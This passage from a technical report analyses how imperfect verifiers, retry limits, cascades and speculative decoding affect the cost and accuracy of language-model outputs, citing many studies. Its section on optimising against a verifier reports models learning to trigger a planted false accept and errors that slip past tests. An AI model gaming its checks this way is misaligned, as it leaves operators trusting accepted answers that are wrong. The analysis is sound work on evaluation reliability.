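The weaker the model, the larger the share (e) of its accepted programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. More attempts raise the chance that the tests accept a program, but not the chance that an accepted program is right. Accuracy with unlimited retries is therefore at most 1 − e. For some of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it. Poor tests on some of the exercises caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were right.

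Retrying also made the accepted answers worse. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of exercises are easy and the rest are hard. An attempt is right 87% of the time on an easy exercise and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through their figures gives:

| Attempt | Chance the exercise is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
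|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2, after one rejection | 83% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3, after two rejections | 97% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

α is 25% throughout. The error share rises because each rejection is evidence that the exercise is hard, and on hard exercises most programs are wrong. The cost formula with a single a for every attempt doesn't allow for this. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worth making here and a third is not, even if computing is free. In the experiments themselves, when the harm was four times the good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models tested, and with a large enough penalty it was zero. The error share rose much more slowly for some models, including the Code Llama family, and Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

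*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalysed the released HumanEval programs of 17 models and found a false-positive rate of 1.5% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found. The paper presents it as a replication, but the two works use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues mean e, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while the reanalysis measured α, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The two findings can therefore both be true. For example, a weak model that is right 20% of the time, with an α of 5%, has an e of 17%. A strong model that is right 90% of the time, with an α of 30%, has an e of 3%. The strong model's e is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger share of them.

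GPT-4o is the strongest generator in both analyses, so neither gives the limit for a current model. Newer evidence shows that tests written by the best current models are still far from sound. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues, then ran those tests on 82,579 proposed fixes already classified as right or wrong. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong fixes but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Claude Opus 5's rejected 86% and accepted 67%. With GPT-5.6-sol's tests as the verifier, a generator that is right 30% of the time could have errors in as many as 35% of its accepted fixes.

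### Why α belongs to the pair

The 1.5% and 31% come from the same tests applied to different generators, so a verifier has no single false-accept rate.

The effect can be large when the verifier is another model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its α rose from 32% to 83% with no change to the verifier. The comparison included only problems where each generator had produced at least one wrong answer, so a different mix of problems can't easily explain the gap. They found that weak models' wrong solutions often contained surface errors such as self-contradictions, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so their solutions looked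 right.

For this reason, Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, insists on measuring α with the generator's own errors, because planted faults or another model's errors may be much easier to catch. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test for weaknesses shared by a model and its verifier. The test compares how often a verifier accepts wrong answers from its own model and from other models, without telling it which model wrote them, and adjusts for each verifier's general leniency.

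Using an old α for a new generator can also distort estimates of how good that generator is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to work back from the acceptance rate to the share of correct answers, which in the notation used here is:

q = (a − α)/(1 − α − β)

If a verifier accepts 30% of incorrect attempts (α) and rejects 10% of correct ones (β), an acceptance rate of 50% means that 33% of attempts are correct. If a new generator's mistakes are harder to spot and α is really 40%, the same acceptance rate means that only 20% are correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using the same error rates for different models by default.

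The problem is easier to correct when the verifier gives a score, because the operator can adjust the passing mark, which isn't possible with a pass-or-fail test suite. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared the wrong answers of a small and a large Llama model under 19 scoring models. With a fixed passing mark, the large model's errors passed more often than the small model's under 16 of the 19. With the mark reset for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the large model's errors passed more often under only 9, about what chance would give.

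### Optimising against a verifier

Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 are correct, 45 are wrong in ways the verifier catches, and 5 are wrong in ways it misses. The verifier accepts 55 answers, of which 9% are wrong. If we then train the generator on its accepted answers until it produces only answers like those, its accuracy will rise from 50% to 91%, and the verifier will accept everything. But α, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, will rise from 10% to 100%, because the only errors left are the ones it misses. The error share among accepted answers, e, will still be 9%, but the verifier will no longer be reducing it. If further training makes the missed errors more common, e will rise while the acceptance rate stays at 100%.

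Selection has a similar effect without any training. An operator who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate may have found the prompt that produces the most correct answers, or the one whose errors most easily pass the verifier. Either would raise the acceptance rate, so the operator can't tell from the logs which it found.

Some kinds of verifier error harm training far more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with imperfect verifiers and concludes that random mistakes mostly slow learning down. In one study, a model trained with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. False accepts that the model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. When researchers built one into an arithmetic verifier,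 the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. Another false accept in the same experiments worked only half the time, and the model never learned to exploit it.

Zhang tested natural flaws instead of artificial ones by training small models on 250 MBPP exercises, rewarding one group for passing the original tests and another for passing the extended ones. Under the original tests, the models' measured success in training was 8.4 percentage points higher, but on new exercises the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. The share of rewarded programs that were false accepts did not grow over the 400 training steps. The untrained models were already producing the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests seem to have let existing errors through without causing new ones.

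Training against a weak verifier doesn't always make a model worse. The danger is greatest when the verifier has a flaw that the model can find and trigger reliably. Zhang's models were small and the training was short, so a stronger model might have found more to exploit. But even in this mild case, the acceptance rate overstated the benefit of training, and detecting that required an independent oracle.

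### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a stronger test suite. The extended MBPP suite has over thirty times as many tests as the original, so it takes longer to run, and Zhang found that some of its tests are wrong. Strengthening only the suites that accept wrong programs takes less work. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and ran both suites on them, which flagged 77 of the 250 exercises. During training, 46% of the accepted programs on those exercises were false accepts, against 2% on the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false accepts, and that an automated repair process in another study fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But finding the weak suites still requires an oracle, and 16 programs per exercise are too few to show that a suite accepts no wrong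 programs.

Adding a second check helps most if it fails on different answers from the first. Suppose two checks each accept 30% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of wrong answers pass both. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, Han's formula gives 15%, because a wrong answer that passes one check is more likely to pass the other. Adding more tests from the same source can help very little. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests for programming tasks that contained a false premise, and the tests reflected the same premise. On one benchmark, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often a wrong program was chosen. On another, it reduced the rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

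An additional check is better if it uses different evidence. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) searches for new inputs on which accepted programs give different outputs. If a problem has only one right output for each input, at least one of those programs must be wrong, even if nobody knows which yet. The operator pays for the extra check on every answer that passed the original one, and also loses more correct answers. Two independent checks that each reject 10% of correct answers will together reject 19%.

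Continuing audits guard against changes in the tasks or the generator. Sending 1% of accepted answers to a $40 expert adds $0.40 to the cost of each accepted answer. With 10,000 accepted answers a month, that pays for 100 audits, enough to notice almost at once if the error share e jumps to 10%. But a month in which the audits find no errors only shows that e is below 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 30 such months with no changes to the system. During training, the generator changes all the time, so oracle checks may be needed far more often. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, preventing collapse required a trusted verdict every second training step.

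After changing models, the operator has to measure α and e again, because the old values describe the old generator's mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* does this with a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 labelled attempts per task. That may be enough to choose between configurations, but it can't establish that a costly error is rare. In the $40 example, repeating the full audit costs about $3,300 per model change if an error costs $1,000, and about $330,000 if it costs $100,000. At the higher audit cost, keeping an older model with a known error rate may be cheaper than switching to a better one.

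## How many attempts to allow and when to fall back

Tasks differ in difficulty, so each rejection is evidence that the task is hard and that the next attempt is less likely to succeed, as in the programming experiments with weak tests. The cost formula left this out by assuming that attempts are independent. Under that assumption, an attempt worth making once would always be worth making again, so an operator would never stop retrying.

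Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this with logs of a small Llama model that attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times per session, over five sessions. The model's success rate on any one problem hardly changed between sessions, but it varied so much between problems that two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40. In older logs of larger models, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61. Attempts at a task with a given success rate are therefore close to independent, but the operator doesn't know that rate and learns about it from the failures.

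### The stopping rule

Suppose the verifier is sound and n attempts at a task have failed. Let a<sub>n</sub> be the chance that the next one succeeds. By the break-even rule, another attempt is worth making if:

a<sub>n</sub>F > g + v

If success rates p vary between tasks, the chance a<sub>n</sub> that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is the average of p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> divided by the average of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance never rises with n, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is a hard one. Once an attempt isn't worth making, no later one will be, so the operator only has to consider the next attempt when deciding whether to continue.

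Suppose half of all tasks succeed with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half never do, with g + v = $1 and F = $40. A solvable task fails its first n attempts with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and an unsolvable one always does. So after n failures, the task is solvable with probability 1/(1 + 2<sup>n</sup>), and a<sub>n</sub> is half of that.

| Failures so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Expected saving from the next attempt |
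|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | $10.00 |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | $6.67 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | $4.00 |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% | $2.22 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 2.9% | $1.18 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.5% | $0.61 |

The fifth attempt is expected to save $1.18 and costs $1, so it is just worth making. The sixth is not, so the operator should allow five attempts and then fall back. This costs an average of $24.09 per task, compared with $31.00 for a single attempt and $26.02 for ten. With a cap of 38 attempts, the loop costs $40 per task, as much as sending every task to the expert. The choice of K can therefore turn a saving into a loss, which could not happen if attempts were independent.

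The cap is not very sensitive to the price of the fallback. If F were $400, the rule would allow only eight attempts. The cap is more sensitive to how difficulty varies across tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) models difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters b and c, the average success rate is b/(b + c), and after n failures the next attempt succeeds with probability b/(b + c + n). If b = 0.5 and c = 1.5, a first attempt succeeds 25% of the time, as before, but the rule now allows 18 attempts because many of the hard tasks are difficult but not impossible.

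An operator can therefore choose the cap on attempts using a pilot run with a generous cap, but not from the first-attempt success rate. Of the pilot tasks that failed n times, the share that succeed on the next attempt is an estimate of a<sub>n</sub>.

A loop with an unsound verifier should stop sooner, because the expected loss from accepting a wrong answer grows as failures accumulate.

### How coverage grows with attempts

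Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt succeeds. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early measurements, with up to 10,000 attempts per task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The eight Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

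Coverage grows much more slowly than it would with independent attempts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would solve 99% of them, but Brown and colleagues found coverage of 82.9% after 100 attempts and 98.4% after 10,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow growth to tasks with tiny success rates. The chance of repeated failure on any single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but these tasks make the average over all tasks fall only as a power of that number.

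Slow growth can still be worth paying for if attempts are cheap. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 cost $0.0072 per attempt and fixed 29.6% of the software issues within five attempts, so each fix cost at most about $0.12. The additional fixes from attempts 6 to 250 cost between $3 and $5 each, even if the operator stopped as soon as an issue was fixed. That is at least 24 times as much, but still far less than a programmer would charge. These figures leave out the cost of running the tests and the losses from bad fixes that pass them.

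A later experiment shows a sharper limit. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted 290 very hard mathematics problems 32 times each. The counts of solved problems imply the other two columns here:

| Attempts | Problems solved by the end | Chance that an attempt solves a remaining problem | F must exceed g + v by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
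| 1 | 85 | 29% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 101 | 7.8% | 13 |
| 3–4 | 114 | 3.5% | 29 |
| 5–8 | 123 | 1.3% | 77 |
| 9–16 | 130 | 0.5% | 190 |
| 17–32 | 134 | 0.16% | 630 |

If the fallback costs $40 and each attempt costs $1, the operator should stop after about four attempts. Epoch AI also picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 attempt each another 100 times, but it solved none.

Newer results on retries vary widely. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent building computer games completed 11 of 29 tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. The second attempt solved a third of the tasks that had failed, and the third solved one of the remaining twelve, but the sample is too small to justify a particular cap on attempts. With one method of choosing the programming language, the GPT-5 programming loop of Ha Xuan and colleagues passed the tests 91.8% of the time on the first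 attempt and 93.8% within three. Despite the high first-attempt pass rate, retries fixed only about a quarter of the failures.

All of this assumes a verifier that can recognise the right answer. When Brown and colleagues instead chose among the mathematics answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick point out that voting converges on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose it.

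An operator with many tasks and a limited budget must also decide which task gets the next attempt. Meir and colleagues prove that the best order is to try every task once, then repeat with the tasks that failed. The proof covers any strategy that makes independent attempts at each task, and it extends to imperfect verifiers as long as α + β is below 1. On SWE-bench Lite, this order reached the same coverage as finishing each task before starting the next, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The comparison favors this order because the alternative keeps retrying a task until it succeeds, even if success is very unlikely. If the operator can afford every attempt that the stopping rule allows, the order doesn't affect the cost.

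### Retrying with feedback

The stopping rule assumes that each attempt starts afresh. Many loops instead show the generator its failed answer and ask for a better one, which may raise the chance of success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic submit up to 999 answers per task in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark. Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most with expert-knowledge questions and software issues. Newer models usually achieved more with large budgets, so a cap chosen for an old model may be too low for its successor.

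They also ended a run when a separate model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. This rule makes sense for most loops, since a program that rejected an answer once will reject it again.

Revising can also break a correct answer, but only if the verifier has wrongly rejected it, because the loop stops once an answer is accepted. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, assume that a revision fixes a wrong answer with probability r and breaks a correct one with probability d. If the current answer is correct with probability b, another revision changes that probability by (1 − b)r − bd. Revising therefore helps only while b is below r/(r + d). If revisions fix 40% of wrong answers and break 10% of correct ones, the operator should stop once the current answer is 80% likely to be correct.

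The acceptance rate can be misleading here because it may keep rising while the answers get worse. On grade-school word problems, accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher when stopping by this rule than when always making five revisions, with an average of only 0.72 revisions. Wu and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, so the gain in ordinary use is likely to be much smaller.

### A cheap verifier in front of a costly one

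Many operators have two verifiers, such as a scoring model that costs almost nothing and an expert who is nearly always right. They can use the score alone to accept some answers and reject others, then send the rest to the expert.

Suppose the cheap verifier gives an answer a score p, and a proportion p of answers with that score are correct. Let c be the price of the costly check, which we take to be faultless, and M the cost of throwing away a correct answer. The operator has three options:

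- accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)L
- rejecting it has an expected cost of pM
- sending it to the costly verifier costs c

The costly check is the cheapest option when p is between c/M and 1 − c/L. The operator should reject the answer if p is below that range and accept it if p is above.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove a general version of this result. They minimise the share of answers sent to the costly verifier, plus a penalty λ₁ times the false-accept rate α and a penalty λ₂ times the false-reject rate β. If the cheap score is calibrated, there is a best policy with two thresholds for any penalties. When a range of scores is worth sending to the costly verifier, it runs from q/λ₂ to 1 − (1 − q)/λ₁, where q is the share of answers that are correct.

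In the earlier $40 example, a faultless $20 reviewer who checked every attempt cost more than the loop saved. Now suppose a calibrated score is available, an error costs $1,000, and rejecting a correct answer means paying the expert $40. The reviewer should then read only answers that score between 0.5 and 0.98. If a review cost more than about $38, the lower threshold would exceed the upper one and no answer would be worth reviewing. The operator would instead accept answers that scored above L/(L + M), or 0.96.

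The usefulness of the cheap verifier depends on its calibration and sharpness. Calibration means that the scores are accurate as probabilities, so 70% of the answers scoring 0.7 are correct. Sharpness means that the scores are often close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every answer a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated if 30% of answers were correct, but it couldn't distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. A sharp verifier saves money because most of the spending goes on answers with middling scores, and it leaves few of those.

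Few scores are calibrated in practice, so Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns the thresholds during use. The operator chooses target values for α and β, and the algorithm then handles each answer as follows:

1. It compares the cheap score with the current thresholds and sends every answer between them to the costly verifier.
2. It accepts most answers above the upper threshold and rejects most below the lower one, but sends a small random share of these to the costly verifier too.
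3. If the costly verifier finds a wrong answer that scored above the upper threshold, the algorithm raises that threshold. If the wrong answer scored lower, it lowers the threshold slightly.
4. It adjusts the lower threshold in the same way, using the correct answers.

The relative sizes of the adjustments determine the error rate. With a 5% target for α, the upward adjustment is 19 times the downward one, so the two balance when one wrong answer in 20 scores above the threshold. The algorithm also gives extra weight to the random checks. If it checks one confident answer in ten, each verdict counts ten times. Without random checks, it could accept wrong answers indefinitely without detecting them.

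For any sequence of tasks and any cheap verifier, the method guarantees a limit on how far α can exceed its target, and this limit shrinks as wrong answers accumulate. With a step size of 0.05 and random checks on 10% of confident answers, the limit is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. The measured rates were much closer to their targets, between 4.3% and 5.3% in one set of tests with 5% targets. Both the guarantee and the measurements apply to averages over all tasks, so α could still be much higher for one kind of task.

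The savings were largest on small sudoku puzzles, where the verifiers checked each digit as the model proposed it. With a costly check on every digit, the model solved 44.2% of puzzles using 5.32 costly checks per puzzle. With targets of 1%, it solved 43.1% using 2.87, a reduction of 46%. With the cheap verifier alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the cheap scores were less sharp, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60% while costly checks fell from 2.8 to 2 per problem. That saved about 23 costly checks for each correct answer lost, compared with about 220 for sudoku. The savings on mathematics aren't worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than about 23 checks.

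### Choosing among several cheap verifiers

A cheap verifier that works well on easy tasks may be overconfident on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a pool of cheap verifiers, each with its own pair of thresholds. For each answer, the algorithm picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have so far been cheap and agreed with the costly verifier. Hajihashemi and Shen prove a similar guarantee on α and β. They also prove that, over a long run, the average combined penalty for cost and disagreement approaches that of the best single verifier in the pool.

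The test used a pool of two small Qwen models as cheap verifiers, priced at 0.1 and 0.2 of a costly check. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate answers to each question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly and the average checking cost per answer, on a scale where checking every answer with the costly verifier would cost 1.

| Task | Smaller verifier alone | Larger verifier alone | Pool |
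|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67.8% at 0.37 | 69.8% at 0.34 | 73.3% at 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% at 0.37 | 72.5% at 0.40 | 85.5% at 0.37 |
| Trivia | 80.3% at 0.29 | 80.5% at 0.34 | 83.3% at 0.28 |
| Algebra | 92.7% at 0.27 | 93.8% at 0.37 | 96.7% at 0.26 |

The pool was more accurate and cheaper on all four tasks. It also kept α below the 20% target, while the single verifiers' rates ranged from 26% to 84%. On the mathematics problems, the algorithm chose the smaller verifier for 55% of easy questions and 19% of hard ones, although it had no difficulty labels.

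It is hard to say how much of the gain came from choosing between verifiers, because the pool's scores also took into account how many other candidate answers agreed with the one under review, while the single verifiers' scores did not. This difference may matter a great deal, since on the mathematics problems the Qwen models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. A fairer test would give the agreement signal to the single verifiers too. The "costly verifier" for mathematics and trivia was also GPT-4o, which itself makes mistakes.

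### What to fall back on

The fallback determines F, and therefore how many attempts to allow. The last column of this table shows the stopping rule applied to the tasks described above, half of which are solvable.

| Fallback | What F consists of | Example | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing version | the improvement forgone | $12 | 3 |
| Call a stronger model | its attempt and the check | $5 | 1 |
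| Call a person | pay, delay and standby time | $40 | 5 |
| Refuse | the value of an answer | $100 | 6 |

Keeping the existing version is the safest choice when the generator is used to improve something that already works, such as a program that could run faster. If every attempt fails, the only losses are the money spent on the attempts and the missed improvement. Keeping the existing version is less attractive if it is faulty, because the fault keeps causing losses.

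Refusing to answer makes sense when there is no trusted method, or when a wrong answer is worse than none. The answer may be worth far more to the customer than the price of the service.

When the fallback is a stronger model, it can probably solve most of what the cheap model can, so a success by the cheap model saves only the price of calling the stronger one. If that price is $5, the first cheap attempt saves an expected $1.25 and the second only $0.83, so one attempt is enough. This holds even if tasks that both models fail go to a $40 expert, because the cheap model couldn't have solved those tasks with more attempts.

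Running a weaker model several times sometimes solves as many problems as running a stronger one once. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, one run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, the same share that the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved across ten runs. The choice then depends on whether one Pro run costs less than the repeated runs. Sometimes, though, a stronger model solves problems that repeated runs of weaker models have not. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems that no model had solved before on any run.

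A fallback model should also differ from the generator in some useful way. Epoch AI compared six groups of model runs on FrontierMath. Of the 165 problems that any model had solved by October 2025, 140 were solved by at least two of the groups. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group did. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because only it could search the web.

### The hidden costs of a human fallback

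An expert's fee of $40 per task leaves out several costs, including delay. Every task that reaches the expert has already waited through the failed attempts. Suppose waiting costs $0.10 per minute, an attempt takes ten minutes, and the expert takes an hour. An attempt then costs $2 in total and the fallback costs $46, so the rule allows four attempts instead of five. If the task must also wait twelve hours for the expert to return to work, F rises to $118 and the fifth attempt is again worthwhile.

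The operator may also have to pay for the expert's idle time. Suppose an expert earns $400 a day and used to do all ten of the day's tasks. With five attempts allowed, the loop costs about $35 a day to run and leaves about five tasks for the expert. If the operator still has to employ the expert all day, the total rises from $400 to $435, so the loop saves money only if the expert has other useful work to do. Hiring someone for half a day would be risky, because on about one day in 15 at least eight of the ten tasks would fall back, and all ten would if the generator went out of service.

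The tasks that reach the expert are also the hardest. Meir and colleagues show how each round of attempts removes mostly easy tasks and leaves a harder mix. In the example, the generator can't do 97% of the tasks left after five failed attempts. Tasks that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. On FrontierMath, for instance, models solved more of the problems in the lower difficulty tiers.

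Suppose the $40 fee is an average of $20 for tasks the generator can solve and $60 for those it can't. The loop then takes over only the $20 tasks, so F in the stopping rule is $20. The rule allows four attempts, and the saving is $6.44 per task instead of $15.91. The average fee for the tasks that still reach the expert rises to nearly $60. An operator therefore needs to time the expert separately on tasks the loop solved and tasks it failed, using the lower fee to set the cap on attempts and the higher one to budget for staff.

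## When the verifier is another model

A human reviewer is often the most expensive part of a loop, so many operators have a second language model do the checking, commonly through speculative decoding or a cascade. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them, which speeds up generation. In a cascade, a cheap model answers the whole question, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether to accept the answer or send the question to a more expensive model. Standard speculative decoding guarantees the same output distribution as the large model alone, while a cascade has no such guarantee.

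### Speculative decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full run of the model. Much of that time goes on moving data through memory, not on arithmetic, so a large model can check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to write one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, take advantage of this as follows:

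1. The small model drafts m tokens in a row.
2. In a single run, the large model calculates its own probabilities for every drafted position and the one after.
3. For each drafted token x in turn, the algorithm compares s(x), the small model's probability, with p(x), the large model's. If p(x) is at least s(x), it keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p(x)/s(x).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from the tokens the small model underrates, with probabilities proportional to p(x) − s(x).
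5. If it rejects nothing, it draws one additional token from the large model's probabilities.

Each run of the large model therefore produces between 1 and m + 1 tokens, never fewer than it would write alone.

The output has exactly the large model's distribution. A token x is drafted and accepted with probability s(x) × min(1, p(x)/s(x)), which equals the smaller of s(x) and p(x). These probabilities sum over all tokens to the acceptance rate, a. Each token's shortfall is p(x) minus the smaller of s(x) and p(x), and the shortfalls sum to 1 − a, the probability of a rejection. After a rejection, the replacement step picks a token with probability proportional to its shortfall. This adds exactly the missing probability to each token, bringing its total to p(x).

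For example, suppose the two models are choosing the next word after "the cat sat on the":

| Next word | Small model | Large model | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| sofa | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| roof | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The acceptance rate is 80%. The small model proposes "mat" too often, so the algorithm rejects two in seven of those drafts and replaces them with "sofa" or "roof".

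Speculative decoding works with any small model. A bad one wastes time but can't make the text worse. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), which describes a similar method developed at DeepMind, adds that rounding in the hardware can cause small differences. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that outputs varied in practice, but they also varied without speculative decoding whenever the number of requests processed together changed.

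The faster version's text is guaranteed to be as good as the large model's, but not to be correct. If the large model gets 39% of questions wrong, the faster version does too.

### How much time it saves

If the large model accepts each draft independently with probability a, one run produces (1 − a<sup>m+1</sup>)/(1 − a) tokens on average. Let c be the time the small model takes per token, as a fraction of one run of the large model. Then:

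speed-up = (1 − a<sup>m+1</sup>) / [(1 − a)(1 + mc)]

With a single draft this is (1 + a)/(1 + c), so drafting saves time whenever a is greater than c. Leviathan and colleagues give these figures for a small model whose cost is negligible:

| Acceptance rate | Tokens drafted | Speed-up | Arithmetic, compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1.96 | 1.53 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.53 | 1.58 |
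| 80% | 5 | 3.69 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.86 | 1.60 |

The arithmetic goes up because the large model also processes drafts that it then rejects.

A drafter whose tokens are accepted more often can still give a smaller speedup. In translation tests with an 11-billion-parameter model, a drafter with 77 million parameters had 62% of its tokens accepted and made the system 2.6 times faster. One with 800 million parameters had 71% accepted but made the system only 1.4 times faster, because each draft took longer. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the break-even rule that a change speeds up the system if it raises the number of tokens per step by a larger proportion than it raises the time per step.

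The speed-up also shrinks on busy servers, where the chip has less idle capacity for work on rejected drafts. Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 1.73 to 1.21 times as the number of requests processed together rose from 1 to 128. Zhou and colleagues tested a newer drafter with the large model sampling its words and the small one always proposing its most likely word. The speed-up was 2.67 times for one request at a time but 1.49 times for 64 together. With 64 requests, doubling the number of tokens checked per run from 8 to 16 left almost no speed-up. Even so, the method is now standard in commercial systems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning both come with drafters.

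An operator can get more speed by giving up the guarantee that the text matches what the large model would have written. Leviathan and colleagues describe a lenient version in which the algorithm divides the small model's probability for a token by ten before comparing it with the large model's. This raises the speed-up in one translation test from 2.5 times to 5 times. No token then appears with more than ten times the probability the large model gives it.

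### Model cascades

A cascade can save more money than speculative decoding because the expensive model never processes the easy questions. The break-even rule applies, with F as the price of the expensive model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes an early cascade, FrugalGPT, that matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at a fifth of the cost. In the paper's own preliminary test on grade-school word problems, a cascade scored 97.95%, against 97.88% for the expensive model, and cost 2.19 times less. That figure would have been 2.70 if the cost of checking were left out.

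The judge in a cascade has to work out whether an answer is true, so it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Speculative decoding, by contrast, is exact because its check compares two probabilities that the models have already calculated.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often a model acting as verifier, or judge, is wrong. The cheap models, called students, were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The judges were OpenAI models that saw the problem and the student's working but not the answer key. The oracle was a comparison of the student's final answer with the key.

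With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on grade-school problems, the false-accept rate α rose from 0.12 for the smallest student to 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter one, though the differences among the three largest students were within the margin of error. This agrees with the earlier finding that stronger generators' mistakes are harder to spot, but again, a higher α doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. The measurement may also exaggerate the rise. If some correct answers were marked wrong against the answer key, the judge would have been right to accept them, and they would make up a larger share of a strong student's supposed errors.

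A stronger judge catches far more wrong answers. On hard competition problems, with the same 7-billion-parameter student, α was 0.42 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and about 0.05 when GPT-4.1 was. But GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of the questions, more than the 39% the student got wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that paying for a better judge cancels the saving.

That conclusion seems too strong. A faultless judge would have escalated 39%, so most escalations come from the student's errors rather than an overcautious judge. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the correct answers. In return, wrong answers that reached the user fell from about 16% of all questions to 2%.

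The price of the judge matters more. GPT-4.1 checked every answer and accepted 54%, so the cascade saves money only if a student's answer and its check together cost less than 54% of an answer from the expensive model. A short verdict on a short solution may well be cheap enough. But when GPT-6 Astra checked its own arithmetic, checking used 87% as many tokens as solving. If a check cost 87% as much as an answer from the expensive model, the cascade would cost at least a third more than sending every question to that model.

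### When the expensive model makes the same mistakes

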